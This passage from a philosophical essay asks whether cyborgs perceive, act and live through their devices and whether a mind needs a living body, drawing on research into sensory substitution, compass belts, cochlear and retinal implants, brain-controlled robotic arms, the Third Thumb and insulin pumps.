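Thompson doubts that there is anybody to have the experience in the robot O'Regan envisages. That doubt doesn't arise for a person with a sensory device, but it remains open whether the device takes part in the person's perceiving or only supplies signals that the person interprets. A device that takes part has undergone incorporation, meaning that it has become part of the body with which the person perceives rather than an object the person uses.

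The usual example of perceiving through a device is a blind person's cane. Bach-y-Rita (2003) describes the user as perceiving surrounding objects through what the tip touches. By contrast, someone who reads a bearing off a compass infers where north is rather than perceiving it. Perceiving through a device doesn't depend on whether the device is implanted, since a cane stays outside the body, while a chip under the skin that only unlocks doors gives its owner nothing to perceive.

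### The camera and the dental chair

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a system that turned a camera's picture into touch. This is an example of sensory substitution, in which one sense receives information that normally comes through another. According to *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind*, Bach-y-Rita thought that blind people had lost only the use of their eyes and could get the missing information by another route. Most scientists at the time believed that the visual areas of a blind person's brain no longer worked.

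*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes the apparatus. The user sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid. A television camera stood on a tripod, and each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. The user could aim the camera and zoom in.

Beginners could follow a moving stripe almost at once, but shapes took longer. When the camera stayed fixed and nobody corrected them, people trying to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart were still close to chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60 per cent accuracy after 54 trials, where chance was 33 per cent. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right by the third block of 18 trials. Experienced users learned to identify about 25 everyday objects, such as a coffee cup and a telephone. A new object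 could take 15 minutes to identify at first, but often took less than 10 seconds by the fifth attempt.

White and colleagues tested 25 people who had been blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people. Some took part in only one experiment. The most striking results come from seven people whom the researchers studied closely because they were good at using the system. Each had over 40 hours of practice. A 1969 report on the same system, excerpted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, describes six extensively trained users.

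The best-known claim about the system is that users came to feel objects out in the world. They described sensations on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues report this of their users in general and don't say how many described it. Some users also ducked when a sudden zoom enlarged the image on their backs.

*Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) points out that philosophers have relied heavily on one further account, by Guarniero, a philosophy student who trained on the system. He wrote in 1974 that the sensations soon stopped feeling as if they were on his back, but added that objects had a top, a bottom and two sides "but no depth". This makes it hard to use him as evidence that objects appeared at a distance, though other users did describe depth.

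### Does the user have to move the camera?

White and colleagues suggested that people locate what they feel in a stable outside world if, and only if, changes in the input exactly match their own movements of the sensor. Sensorimotor theorists, including O'Regan and Noë, adopted the claim that this match is necessary. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, argues instead that the perceptual system has to infer the cause of the stimulation from all the evidence it has. A user's own movements would be excellent evidence, but perhaps not the only evidence.

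The 1970 results are mixed on this point. Experienced blind users could tell vertical from horizontal stripes almost perfectly, mostly without moving the camera. But they all moved it to judge which edge of a tilted checkerboard was farther away. They were right 83 per cent of the time on that task, where guessing would give 25 per cent and sighted people looking at a visual display scored 97 per cent. Control of the camera clearly helped people to learn and to judge depth. It is harder to show that perception requires it, as with Held and Hein's kittens.

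Auvray and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, distinguish three things that the phrase "out in the world" combines: an object, a space for it to be in, and a link between the person's movements and the stimulation. They gave 60 people a device that turned a camera's picture into sound, without telling them what the device was. Someone who hasn't been told might notice that turning their head changes the sound and still not take the sound to come from an object.

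Perceiving through a device does not seem to require fine detail. Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice (2016) cite evidence that people can come to locate a source outside themselves with a single vibrator. They also point out that, after decades of research, no general-purpose device for turning vision into touch is reliable enough for everyday life.

### Seven weeks with a sense of north

Humans have no known sense of magnetic north, so a device that supplies one offers a cleaner test than a substitute for sight. The feelSpace belt contains a compass and a ring of vibrators. The vibrator nearest north buzzes, so the buzz moves round the waist as the wearer turns.

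In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues had nine people wear the belt during all waking hours for seven weeks, while five others wore no belt. Both groups did the same outdoor navigation training for about an hour and a half a day.

The clearest changes were self-reported. Eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. One wearer wrote that "space is getting wider and deeper". The wearers described being more aware of where places were relative to one another and to themselves, not feeling a magnetic field. On a five-point scale, wearers' ratings of their spatial perception rose by about 0.11 points a week, or two-thirds of a point over the study, while the controls' ratings stayed flat.

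König and colleagues found that the belt did not significantly improve navigation when people walked a winding path of about 20 metres and then tried to return to the start while remembering some numbers. They suggest that on such short paths the sense of balance is still reliable enough by itself. An earlier study with simpler paths had found an improvement, but it had only four participants.

The evidence from the brain measures is weaker than it first appears. Wearers had more rapid-eye-movement sleep on the first night of training, which fits with learning a skill. But a second sleep measure fell, when König and colleagues had expected it to rise. After seven weeks, brain areas involved in planning movement were less active during a navigation task in the scanner, as one might expect if the task had become easier. However, this change did not differ significantly between wearers and controls,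 so it may have come from doing the task a second time.

The wearers also knew they were supposed to be acquiring a new sense. A control group whose belts buzzed without tracking north would have shown how much of the reported change came from expectation. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) gives the reports some support. It found that trained wearers learned the compass directions and layout of a virtual environment better. The gain was smaller for routes, and results varied widely between people.

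### Tests that don't depend on reports

If a person has come to perceive north, they should not be able to stop perceiving it at will. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022) based a test on this idea in *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?* Their device, the NaviEar, plays a bubbling sound that works like wind on the ears. It is loud on both sides when the wearer faces north, loud only on the left when they face east, and silent when they face south.

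Ten people, including one of the researchers, trained for about five days and became faster and mostly more accurate at using the signal. But their performance hardly suffered when the researchers rotated the signal by a quarter turn, and a false signal didn't divert blindfolded users from a set path. Witzel and colleagues conclude that users had probably treated the sound as an audible compass and worked out its meaning. Yet half of them reported aftereffects, such as hearing the bubbles or knowing the compass directions for some minutes after taking the device off.

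Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, got a much stronger result in the laboratory. Blindfolded people sat on a motorised chair and heard a waterfall that seemed to stay in the north. The experimenters then made the waterfall move by the wrong amount when the chair turned. In one condition, a real half-turn moved it by only a quarter-turn, and in another by a full circle. Afterwards the chair turned without the sound, and people estimated how far it had turned.

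Training had changed their sense of turning. In the second experiment, each extra 100 degrees of rotation felt like about 115 degrees before training with the reduced signal and about 74 afterwards. Training with the exaggerated signal raised the figure from 87 to 114. Much of the effect remained when people returned, typically five days later. There was no signal during these tests, so people can't have been interpreting it. But the waterfall imitated a natural distant sound, which people already know how to hear. The experiment therefore shows that an artificial signal can recalibrate an existing sense, but it gives less reason to think that anyone acquired a new one.

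Another approach, which *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (2024) recommends, is to test whether people combine a new signal with a familiar one. Suppose two independent cues to an object's distance have typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂. The best weighted average of them has an error of

σ = σ₁σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two cues are each off by 10 cm, combining them should reduce the error to about 7 cm. People come close to this with familiar cues. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, gave 78 people an hour's training with a new cue to depth. Only some people became more precise by combining the new cue with a familiar one, and retests suggested that these individual differences were stable. But as a group, they relied more on whichever cue was more reliable.

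More practice may not help people combine a new cue with others. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), a few people trained for 12 hours with a new cue to weight. Before the training, two of them benefited from combining cues. Afterwards, one of those two no longer did, and one other person had begun to. Even a reliable benefit would not prove that people perceive weight through the new cue, since someone who deliberately averages two estimates also becomes more precise.

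### Implants that feed an existing nerve

Cochlear implants have been far more successful than any of these devices, and more than a million people have received one. A processor behind the ear divides sound into frequency bands and sends each to an electrode in the inner ear, which stimulates the auditory nerve. Common models have at most 22 electrodes, while a healthy ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells, which send the brain most of its information about sound. New users often find voices squeaky or robotic, partly because the electrodes stimulate parts of the inner ear that normally respond to higher pitches. Voices usually sound more natural after some months, and many users can hold a conversation by phone. Adults who were born deaf and receive an implant late tend to understand much less speech, so a working nerve and a good signal are not enough for understanding speech.

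Implants for sight are cruder, and they differ in whether eye movements change the input, which matters to the sensorimotor theory. The Argus II, in clinical use from the early 2010s, had 60 electrodes on the retina and a camera mounted on glasses. Moving the eyes did not move the camera, so users had to scan with their heads. PRIMA, a newer implant, is a light-sensitive chip of 378 pixels under the retina. Glasses project the camera's image onto it in infrared, so an eye movement changes which part of the image falls on the chip, much as in ordinary sight. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025 that 26 of the 32 people they tested after a year could read meaningfully more of an eye chart with PRIMA. The users had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, and electronic magnification helped them. The trial compared people with their own earlier sight and had no control group.

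### Sight, touch or something like reading

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether users of Bach-y-Rita's system were seeing. Some say they were, if dimly, because they used light to detect shapes at a distance. Others say they were feeling vibrations and had learned what these meant. In one study, people who used the vOICe, a device that turns pictures into sound, described the experience differently depending on the task. Locating an object seemed more like seeing, and identifying it more like hearing. A few compared the experience to having sonar.

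Brain activity has not settled the question. Trained blind users often show activity in visual areas, which may indicate sight, but stimulating those areas can produce a feeling of touch in some users. When researchers magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of people who had trained with a version of the device that works on the tongue, three of eight early-blind and one of five late-blind users felt something on the tongue.

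Deroy and Auvray think both sides wrongly assume that using such a device is a form of perceiving. They compare it to reading. A reader already understands speech and learns a code that links marks on paper to spoken words. Decoding becomes automatic in time, but it still depends on understanding speech. The vOICe also uses a code. It scans a picture from left to right and converts height into pitch and brightness into loudness. Users learn the code partly through explicit teaching, and they learn new objects faster when those objects belong to a category they trained on. They have not shown that they can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. Deroy and Auvray predict that users will make readers' mistakes, such as missing a small reversal in a familiar pattern, as people do when they read "jugde" as "judge".

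This explains the slow progress of the devices well. Deroy and Auvray themselves say it fits arbitrary codes, like the vOICe's, better than it fits the dental chair, where a square in front of the camera produced a square on the user's back.

A sensorimotor theorist can answer that readers cannot explore what they are reading about. If someone walks round a cup with a camera, the handle comes into view, but walking round the word "cup" reveals nothing about the cup. On O'Regan and Noë's account of how the senses differ, a device would give a visual experience to the extent that it reproduces the changes found in seeing, such as an object growing larger as it approaches. They don't see the need for training as a problem, because they think ordinary perceivers also had to learn.

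The reply is good but incomplete. An earpiece could describe whatever the wearer faces ("cup, handle on the left"), and the description would change lawfully with every step, but the wearer would still be understanding sentences. Schumann and O'Regan concede much of the criticism. They agree that there is little solid evidence that earlier devices produced truly perceptual experience, and they blame codes that have no natural connection with the sense that receives them. Their waterfall was an attempt to avoid this problem.

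The dispute over sight and touch matters less for cyborgs than it may seem. A cane user perceives the kerb by touch, but still perceives it through the cane. Only the comparison with reading casts doubt on the claim that people perceive through their devices.

### Three tests for a device

The evidence suggests three tests of whether a device has become part of its user's perception. The first is whether the user's own movements change the signal in a regular way that the user can exploit. The second is whether the user attends to the object rather than the signal, as users did when they stopped noticing the vibrators. The third is whether changing the mapping causes errors that the user can't correct by thought alone, as happened to the people who wore Kohler's reversing goggles.

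No single test is enough to show that someone perceives through a device. Reading passes two of the tests, since fluent readers also attend to the meaning rather than the letters, and mirror writing slows them down even when they understand what has changed. The earpiece passes the test of movement. If a device passes all three, that is strong evidence that its user perceives through it, but not proof.

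| Device | Do the user's movements change the signal lawfully? | Does attention reach the object? | Does a changed mapping cause stubborn errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | yes | yes | yes |
| North-pointing belt | yes | at times, by wearers' accounts | no good evidence |
| Harbisson's antenna | yes | yes, by his account | unknown |
| Map on a phone | partly | mostly to the screen | probably not |

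The cochlear implant is the strongest case of perceiving through a device. Turning the head changes what the microphone picks up, and users hear a friend's voice rather than a train of pulses. In 2002, Qian-Jie Fu and colleagues shifted the frequencies sent to each electrode in three experienced users. The users' understanding of speech dropped at once and had only partly recovered after three months with the new setting.

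The belt is a borderline case. One wearer noticed in the sixth week that they were using the signal without being aware of it, but the NaviEar results suggest that such impressions can go beyond what people's behaviour shows. Some wearers may have incorporated the belt while others did not, which would fit the large individual differences in the experiments on combining cues.

The artist Neil Harbisson was born seeing only shades of grey. An antenna fixed to his skull holds a sensor in front of his forehead and converts the colour it detects into a note, which he hears through the bone. In a 2012 talk he said that he had to memorise the notes at first, but they later became a perception and he began to dream in colour. Ordinary sounds also took on colours, so that a telephone tone seemed green. If that happens without his trying, it is the kind of automatic effect that Witzel and colleagues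 looked for in the NaviEar. The case for incorporation is promising, but it rests largely on the testimony of one person who has made the antenna part of his art. A good experiment would secretly shift the scale by a few notes and test whether he still misjudged colours after someone explained the change, though it would not show whether he experiences green as anyone else does.

A phone map turns with its owner, but people look at it, work out where they are and then look up. If the map is upside down, they need a moment's thought but no retraining. The NaviEar also ran on an Android phone, with headphones and a head-mounted sensor attached, so the phone is not the reason people don't perceive through the map. Whether someone perceives through a phone depends on the program it is running and how far they have mastered it.

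## Whether cyborgs act and live through their devices

A cochlear implant carries signals from the world to a person's nerves. Other devices work in the opposite direction, turning what a person is trying to do into the movement of a machine. The most direct is the brain-computer interface, which records brain activity and uses it to control an external device, such as a robotic arm. Its users certainly make things happen, but it is less clear whether they act through the arm as they would through their own or operate it as a driver operates a crane, especially when the arm's software corrects their commands. Devices such as pacemakers raise a different question, because they help keep a person alive whether or not the person does anything.

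### From neural activity to a moving arm

Someone with a spinal injury can still try to move a paralysed hand, and when they do, neurons in the motor cortex change how fast they fire. Electrodes there pick up the neurons' pulses, and a program called a decoder estimates the intended movement. A simple decoder is a weighted sum:

v = Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − bᵢ)

Here v is the arm's velocity in one direction, fᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, bᵢ is that neuron's usual rate, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose one neuron fires 12 pulses a second above its usual rate and has a weight of 0.5, while another fires 4 below its usual rate and has a weight of −0.25. Together they move the arm to the right at 6 + 1 = 7 cm a second. To find the weights, engineers have the person watch the arm move while trying to make the same movements, then calculate the weights that best fit the neural activity to the arm's velocity.

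In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) added touch to such a system. Their only participant, Nathan Copeland, had been paralysed since a car crash. He could move the robotic hand in three dimensions, turn its wrist and close its grip, and he had practised for about two years using sight alone. The researchers then connected sensors in the robotic fingers to electrodes in the part of his brain that handles touch. The harder the fingers pressed, the stronger the stimulation. Copeland felt the stimulation in his own palm and fingers. He described it as pressure and a gentle tingle in Pittwire's *Adding sense of touch improves control of robotic arm*.

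In the main test, he moved eight objects one at a time onto a platform and poured water from one cup into another. With touch, his median time for a successful attempt fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. He saved most of that time between first contact and lifting the object, which took 4.6 seconds instead of 13.3. He finished an attempt in under five seconds 15 times with touch and only once without it, but he succeeded about as often either way. In separate checks without touch, his control of the arm was no better on the days with touch, so a better decoder doesn't explain the faster times.

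The study had one participant, Copeland, who completed four sessions in each condition and knew when the touch stimulation was on. Still, he told Pittwire that he never had to get used to the stimulation. People who use devices that turn pictures into sound have to learn a code first, but Copeland apparently didn't, presumably because the stimulation reached a part of the brain that already processed signals from his hand.

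Arms of this kind have since become more dependable. In 2025 Karunesh Ganguly's group at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that a paralysed man had controlled one for seven months with little readjustment. His brain activity for each imagined movement shifted slightly from day to day, and the group's decoder allowed for this.

### Learning to use a third thumb

The designer Dani Clode made the Third Thumb, a robotic thumb, for people whose hands already work. The wearer straps it to the little-finger side of the right hand and controls it by pressing sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers.

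Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, trained 20 people with the robotic thumb for five days, while another 11 wore a version that didn't move. The trained group had the thumb switched on for about three hours a day and practised tasks that normally take two hands, such as holding a cup and stirring it. They got better at touching the thumb to each fingertip, even blindfolded. Doing mental arithmetic while building a tower of blocks didn't significantly affect how well they built it. Their sense of controlling the thumb also grew more than the other group's.

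However, the thumb was not yet much help. People with the motionless version, who had to use only their own five fingers, did better on most of the training tasks.

Kieliba and colleagues also scanned people's brains before and after the training, without the thumb on. In the trained group, the patterns of activity for the different fingers of the right hand had become more alike, while those for the left hand had not. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, so the scans are weak evidence that using the thumb caused the change. When 12 of the trained people were scanned again seven to ten days later, the change seemed to have partly faded, though this result was also uncertain. Kieliba and colleagues don't know whether the change helps or harms the hand. The change is in how the brain handles the natural fingers, so it doesn't show that the brain treats the robotic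 thumb as another finger.

Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested the thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96, and found that 98 per cent could move objects with it within the first minute of use. This suggests that the design is easy to use, but it also makes successful use poor evidence of incorporation, because few people would say that a device had become part of a visitor's body after a minute.

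Wearers can't use the thumb while walking, because they need their toes. *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling an extra robotic limb from brain activity while the person's own limbs move normally. The interface relies on the P300, a brain response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus the person is waiting for. If different touches on the skin stand for different commands, the response shows which touch the person was attending to, and so which command they want. At first this must be more like choosing from a menu than bending a finger. It might become automatic with practice, as typing does.

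### When the machine does most of the steering

A device can also take over part of the task. *EgoThumb* (2026) presents an extra thumb that uses vision to grasp and hold objects on its own. In 2025 Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined a brain-computer interface with software that used a camera to predict which object the person wanted. A paralysed participant using a robotic arm moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the software's help, but could not finish the task without it.

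To see whose action such a movement is, suppose an arm takes 20 per cent of its velocity from the decoder and 80 per cent from an autopilot. The user wants a cup straight ahead, but the decoder's inaccurate command would move the hand 3 cm a second to the right and 4 cm a second forward. The autopilot's command would move it 10 cm a second straight ahead.

| Direction | User's share | Autopilot's share | Resulting velocity |
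|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 cm a second |
| Forward | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8.8 cm a second |

The decoded command alone would have sent the hand about 37 degrees off course, but mixing it with the autopilot's command reduced the error to 4 degrees. The autopilot supplied about nine-tenths of the forward movement. Yet it seems right to say that the user picked up the cup, since they wanted the cup, started the movement and could have stopped it.

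Suppose a mug is on the left and a glass is on the right. The user wants the glass and steers right at 6 cm a second, but the autopilot has selected the mug and steers left at the same speed. With the user's command weighted at 20 per cent and the autopilot's at 80, the hand's velocity is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.6 cm a second, so it moves left. If the autopilot never changes its target, the user ends up with a mug they were trying to avoid, and picking it up was not their action. If the autopilot treats the user's steady steering to the right as evidence that it has the wrong target, it switches to the glass, and the user gets what they were reaching for. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether the action is the user's depends on whether they can redirect the arm.

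This fits Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry, which a gliding bird meets even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, add that an agent can let its surroundings take control for a while without ceasing to be an agent, as a lizard does when it plays dead until the cat loses interest. But the lizard can run off when it chooses, so a user who can't override the autopilot is more like a passenger than like the lizard.

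When the arm goes to the mug against the user's will, the autopilot hasn't acted either. The arm and its software don't maintain themselves, and reaching the wrong mug is a failure only by the standards of the user and the engineers. On the enactive account, nobody picked up the mug, just as nobody performs a tremor. The engineers might still be to blame for building an autopilot that doesn't give way to the user.

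A user's feeling of being in control can't settle whether they are acting through a device. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* reviews evidence that people feel they are acting when their brain activity controls a virtual body's movements. This feeling depends partly on whether what they see matches what they intend. An autopilot that ignored the user but happened to guess their intentions correctly could produce the same match.

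Decoders also raise the problem Davidson illustrated with a climber who wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope, and is so unnerved by this wish that he lets go. Suppose a user is annoyed with a visitor and imagines knocking over the visitor's glass. The decoder treats the imagined movement as a command, and the arm knocks over the glass. The user wanted this to happen, and their brain activity caused it, but they didn't do it on purpose. This is a real risk because engineers often calibrate decoders on imagined movements. A separate "go" signal would reduce it.

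### Does the mind extend into the tool?

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks it is often a mistake to treat users and their devices as separate things. In his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he argued that people have always been cyborgs, even without implants, because human brains are so good at making tools part of how they think. When someone multiplies two long numbers on paper, the writing is part of the calculation, not a record of a sum already done in their head.

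Clark and David Chalmers had defended the general idea, the extended mind thesis, in 1998. Their example was Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Otto always carries the notebook and trusts what is written in it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Their parity principle is that we should count a process outside the head as cognitive if we would count it as cognitive inside the head. This is a functionalist argument, and Clark accordingly defines the body by the roles it plays in thinking, whatever it is made of.

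Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, reject the principle's starting point, that what happens in the head is cognitive by itself. They argue that cognition is a relation between a whole organism and its surroundings. They also object that Clark treats thinking as problem-solving and leaves out emotion, through which a body responds to what is good or bad for it. Clark describes brain, body and world as equal partners, but Thompson and Stapleton give the body priority because it maintains the individual for whom things matter.

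Thompson and Stapleton allow that the mind may extend beyond the skin. They distinguish tools that merely extend a person's abilities from those the body incorporates, and propose that something outside the body can be part of the cognitive system only if it is "transparent", meaning that the person experiences the world through it instead of experiencing it as an object. A blind person's cane meets this condition. Otto's notebook probably doesn't, since he has to take it out and read it, though Thompson and Stapleton leave this as a question for research. Inga sometimes has to search her memory too, as Clark could reply, but she doesn't usually find the answer by perceiving something.

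Thompson and Stapleton also suggest that the brain adds transparent tools to its map of the body. The evidence for this is mixed. Tamar Makin, the neuroscientist whose laboratory ran the Third Thumb study, has questioned whether the brain treats tools as part of the hand, Scientific American reports. Her group studied professional litter pickers in London and found that experienced users' brains distinguished the sight of the tool from the sight of a hand more sharply than novices' brains did. A tool could be transparent in use without the brain representing it as a body part, so the finding counts against the suggestion about the brain's map more than against the test.

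In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) goes further and argues that a person and a device can together form an autonomous agent. If each continuously affects the other while they carry out a task, they make up a single system with its own boundary. This system regulates its interaction with the world and pursues something of value, so it meets all three conditions of agency. Tomczyk grants that it meets them only because of its living part, but holds that it doesn't matter where in the system the initiative comes from. Since the pair as a whole isn't alive, Tomczyk concludes that an agent doesn't have to be alive.

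| Candidate | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | yes, if they can redirect the arm | yes |
| Arm and software | no | only in a weak sense | no |
| Person with arm | yes for Tomczyk, doubtful on a stricter test | yes | only through the person |

The argument shows that we can sensibly describe the pair as one agent, but it is less convincing as evidence of a further agent besides the person. Copeland's body would maintain itself without the robotic arm, and the arm would remain intact without him, so they hardly sustain each other. The individuality requirement was meant to ensure that a system's boundary comes from the system itself, but Tomczyk allows observers to draw it differently for different purposes. The argument also gives little reason to expect agents with no living part, since it depends entirely on the living part. Tomczyk's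 case for such agents rests partly on social groups, whose members are held together by language, but those members are alive too.

### A pacemaker, an insulin pump and a leg

Acting through a device is different from living through one. A pacemaker does nothing its owner intends, but some owners would die without it.

An automatic insulin pump is the most interesting case because it closes a loop. In type 1 diabetes the body has lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets other cells take up sugar from the blood. Without insulin a person dies, and too much can also kill. A sensor under the skin estimates the sugar level every few minutes, and a program works out how much insulin to give. In simplified form,

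dose = (G − T) / S − A

where G is the current level, T is the target, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers the level, and A is the insulin from earlier doses that is still working. If G is 12 millimoles per litre, T is 6, S is 2 and A is 1 unit, the dose is 6/2 − 1 = 2 units. The pump gives this in small portions and recalculates after each reading. Because insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to have its full effect, the program also has to predict where the level is heading, and it stops the flow if the level is about to fall too low.

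The pump resembles the sensor-controlled drug capsule that Clynes and Kline proposed in 1960, but it needs more attention than they wanted. Most users still have to enter their meals, and they refill the pump and replace its tubing every few days.

The body didn't make the pump and can't repair it, so the pump isn't part of the living system under the strict definition of autopoiesis. But that definition may be too strict even for animals. Thompson and Stapleton use Di Paolo's example of insects that breathe underwater by trapping a layer of air with tiny hairs. The insect doesn't produce the air, but the layer works as a gill, so Thompson and Stapleton count it as part of the extended living system. They say artificial organs can also be part of such a system, provided the body actively regulates them.

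By this standard the pump does well, because the pump and the body's sugar level control each other. It also passes Barandiaran and colleagues' test for belonging to a self-sustaining network. Insulin delivery depends on other processes in the body, makes others possible, and would soon stop if nobody refilled the pump. The body determines whether the target sugar level is a good one, even if a doctor typed it in. A target of 20, for example, would make the wearer ill.

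The test may be too broad, though. A nurse who measured a patient's blood sugar and injected insulin every hour would complete the same loop, and nobody thinks the nurse is part of the patient's body. An enactivist can reply that the nurse is a separate agent, like the cat that warms her kitten. The pump has no life of its own, so its dosing can reasonably count as part of how the patient's body now regulates itself. This claim is about the process of dosing and doesn't imply that the pump's plastic case is alive, just as the insect's air is not alive.

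The first implanted pacemakers, around 1960, fired at a fixed rate whatever the heart was doing. Later models send a pulse only if a natural beat doesn't come in time, and many speed up when the wearer exercises. A fixed-rate pacemaker acts on the body without responding to it, so the case for counting it as part of the living system is weaker than for a modern one, even if both keep someone alive.

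Someone with a prosthetic leg would survive without it, but may well act through it when walking, as a blind person feels through a cane. Thompson and Stapleton quote one wearer who called a prosthesis "an extension of my body" and judged a new one by how little it could be felt.

| Device | What controls it | Does the person live through it? | Does the person act through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate pacemaker | an internal clock | doubtful | no |
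| Modern pacemaker | the heart's own beats | yes | no |
| Automatic insulin pump | blood sugar and the user's entries | yes | no |
| Prosthetic leg | the wearer's movements | no | yes, with practice |
| Brain-controlled arm | activity in the motor cortex | no | yes, if the user can redirect it |

### Redesigning the body or leaving it

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and some hope to transfer their minds to computers. In *Beyond Disintegration*, Stendera (2022) asks what enactivism implies about these hopes, and finds it less hostile to them than one might expect. Living things have to keep changing to survive. Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's structure, the parts and relations that make it up at a given time, from its organisation, the relations it must keep to remain the kind of system it is. New parts can change the structure a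 great deal without destroying the organisation. It is hard to tell in advance which changes would destroy it, and Stendera doubts that enactivists have a clear answer for creatures as complex as people.

Uploading a mind meets much stronger resistance. Stendera draws on the philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio, who accepts that minds could exist in different materials but denies that a particular mind could move from one to another. He thinks a mind consists partly of one body's history of interacting with its surroundings, and nobody can export that history as a file. An uploaded mind might sincerely claim to be the same person, but it would claim this even if the procedure had killed the original and made a new mind with the same memories. This is a strong objection to treating uploading as a way to survive, but it leaves open whether the upload would be a mind, which depends on whether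 a mind needs a living body.

Enactivists also have their own reason to worry about defeating death. If things matter to an organism because it could cease to exist, then a being that nothing could harm would have nothing to care about. Stendera notes that most transhumanists want to stop ageing, not to become invulnerable, and someone who didn't age could still starve or fall off a cliff. The argument from precariousness therefore gives no reason to prefer a life of 80 years to one of 800. Stendera also worries that people with very different bodies and risks might find it harder to make sense of the world together, especially if only some could afford the changes.

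Stendera also asks whether some implants could leave a person with boundaries or purposes that someone else designed. Users of the Argus II retinal implant depended on its maker for repairs, and could no longer count on them after the company ran into financial trouble around 2020. But someone who used the implant to find a doorway still had their own reasons for going through it. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, is a harder case because it has made some patients unusually impulsive until a doctor changed the settings. If such a patient gambles away their savings, it is unclear how far the wish to gamble was their own.

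## Whether a mind needs a living body

A cyborg always includes a living person, who could perceive and act to some extent without the device. A robot includes nobody of that kind, so whether it can do either depends on what perceiving and acting require. Enactivists argue that both require life. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Something can be at stake for a system only if the system must keep itself going in order to exist.
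2. A system makes sense of a world only if something is at stake for it.
3. A system literally perceives or acts only if it makes sense of a world.
4. Only living things keep themselves going in the required way.

If all four are true, only living things literally perceive or act. The argument doesn't show that everything alive perceives, so an enactivist can accept it and still doubt that oak trees perceive.

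### Which premises could be false

The second premise is more or less a definition, since "sense-making" means evaluating encounters by how they bear on one's own continuation. The first can be a definition too. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, quotes Di Paolo and two colleagues, who define the value of a situation as how much it affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process. By that definition, nothing has value for an ordinary robot, but only because of how they chose to use the word.

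In the ordinary sense, people have something at stake when they could lose something they care about. If the first premise uses that sense, it could be false. A counterexample would be a being that needs no upkeep but still cares about something, such as an indestructible being that minds whether its friends are in pain. We can describe such a being without contradiction, but that is weak evidence that one could exist. Parents who would die for their children are not a counterexample, because they are alive and the premise allows living things to care about more than survival. On the enactive side, Froese points out that it makes no sense to say a river has failed when it runs dry, whereas an animal that can't find water has failed at something. The contrast is convincing, but it doesn't show that metabolism is the only possible source of failure.

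If "at stake" has its technical sense in the first premise and its ordinary sense in the second, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Functionalists object mainly to the third premise. Beer's simulated agent distinguished circles from diamonds by moving, although it had nothing at stake. Enactivists who deny that it literally perceived the shapes need a reason beyond a definition of perceiving. They argue that perceiving requires an agent and that an agent requires norms of its own, but this is a substantial theory that one can reasonably reject.

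The fourth premise would become false if someone built a self-maintaining machine, unless we called the machine alive, as Boden would. Defenders of self-sustaining habits already doubt the premise. In *Embodying cognition*, Casacuberta, Ayala and Vallverdú call themselves enactivists but think continuous coupling with the surroundings and goals the system sets for itself are enough for a mind, and that an artificial system could have both.

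### Replacing a person one part at a time

Since about 1980, philosophers have tested such claims by imagining that surgeons replace someone's brain cells one by one with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. The test is harder for enactivists if the surgeons also replace the rest of the body. Suppose they do this to a woman called Ana over many years.

| What the surgeons replace | What a functionalist would say | What an enactivist would say |
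|---|---|---|
| An arm and both inner ears | Ana perceives and acts as before | The same, since the devices serve a living body |
| Heart, kidneys and pancreas | No change | Ana lives partly through devices that her body regulates |
| Half of her neurons | No change | She is alive and still has needs, but part of her brain no longer maintains itself |
| The other neurons | No change | A living body remains, but it is doubtful whether the controller shares its needs |
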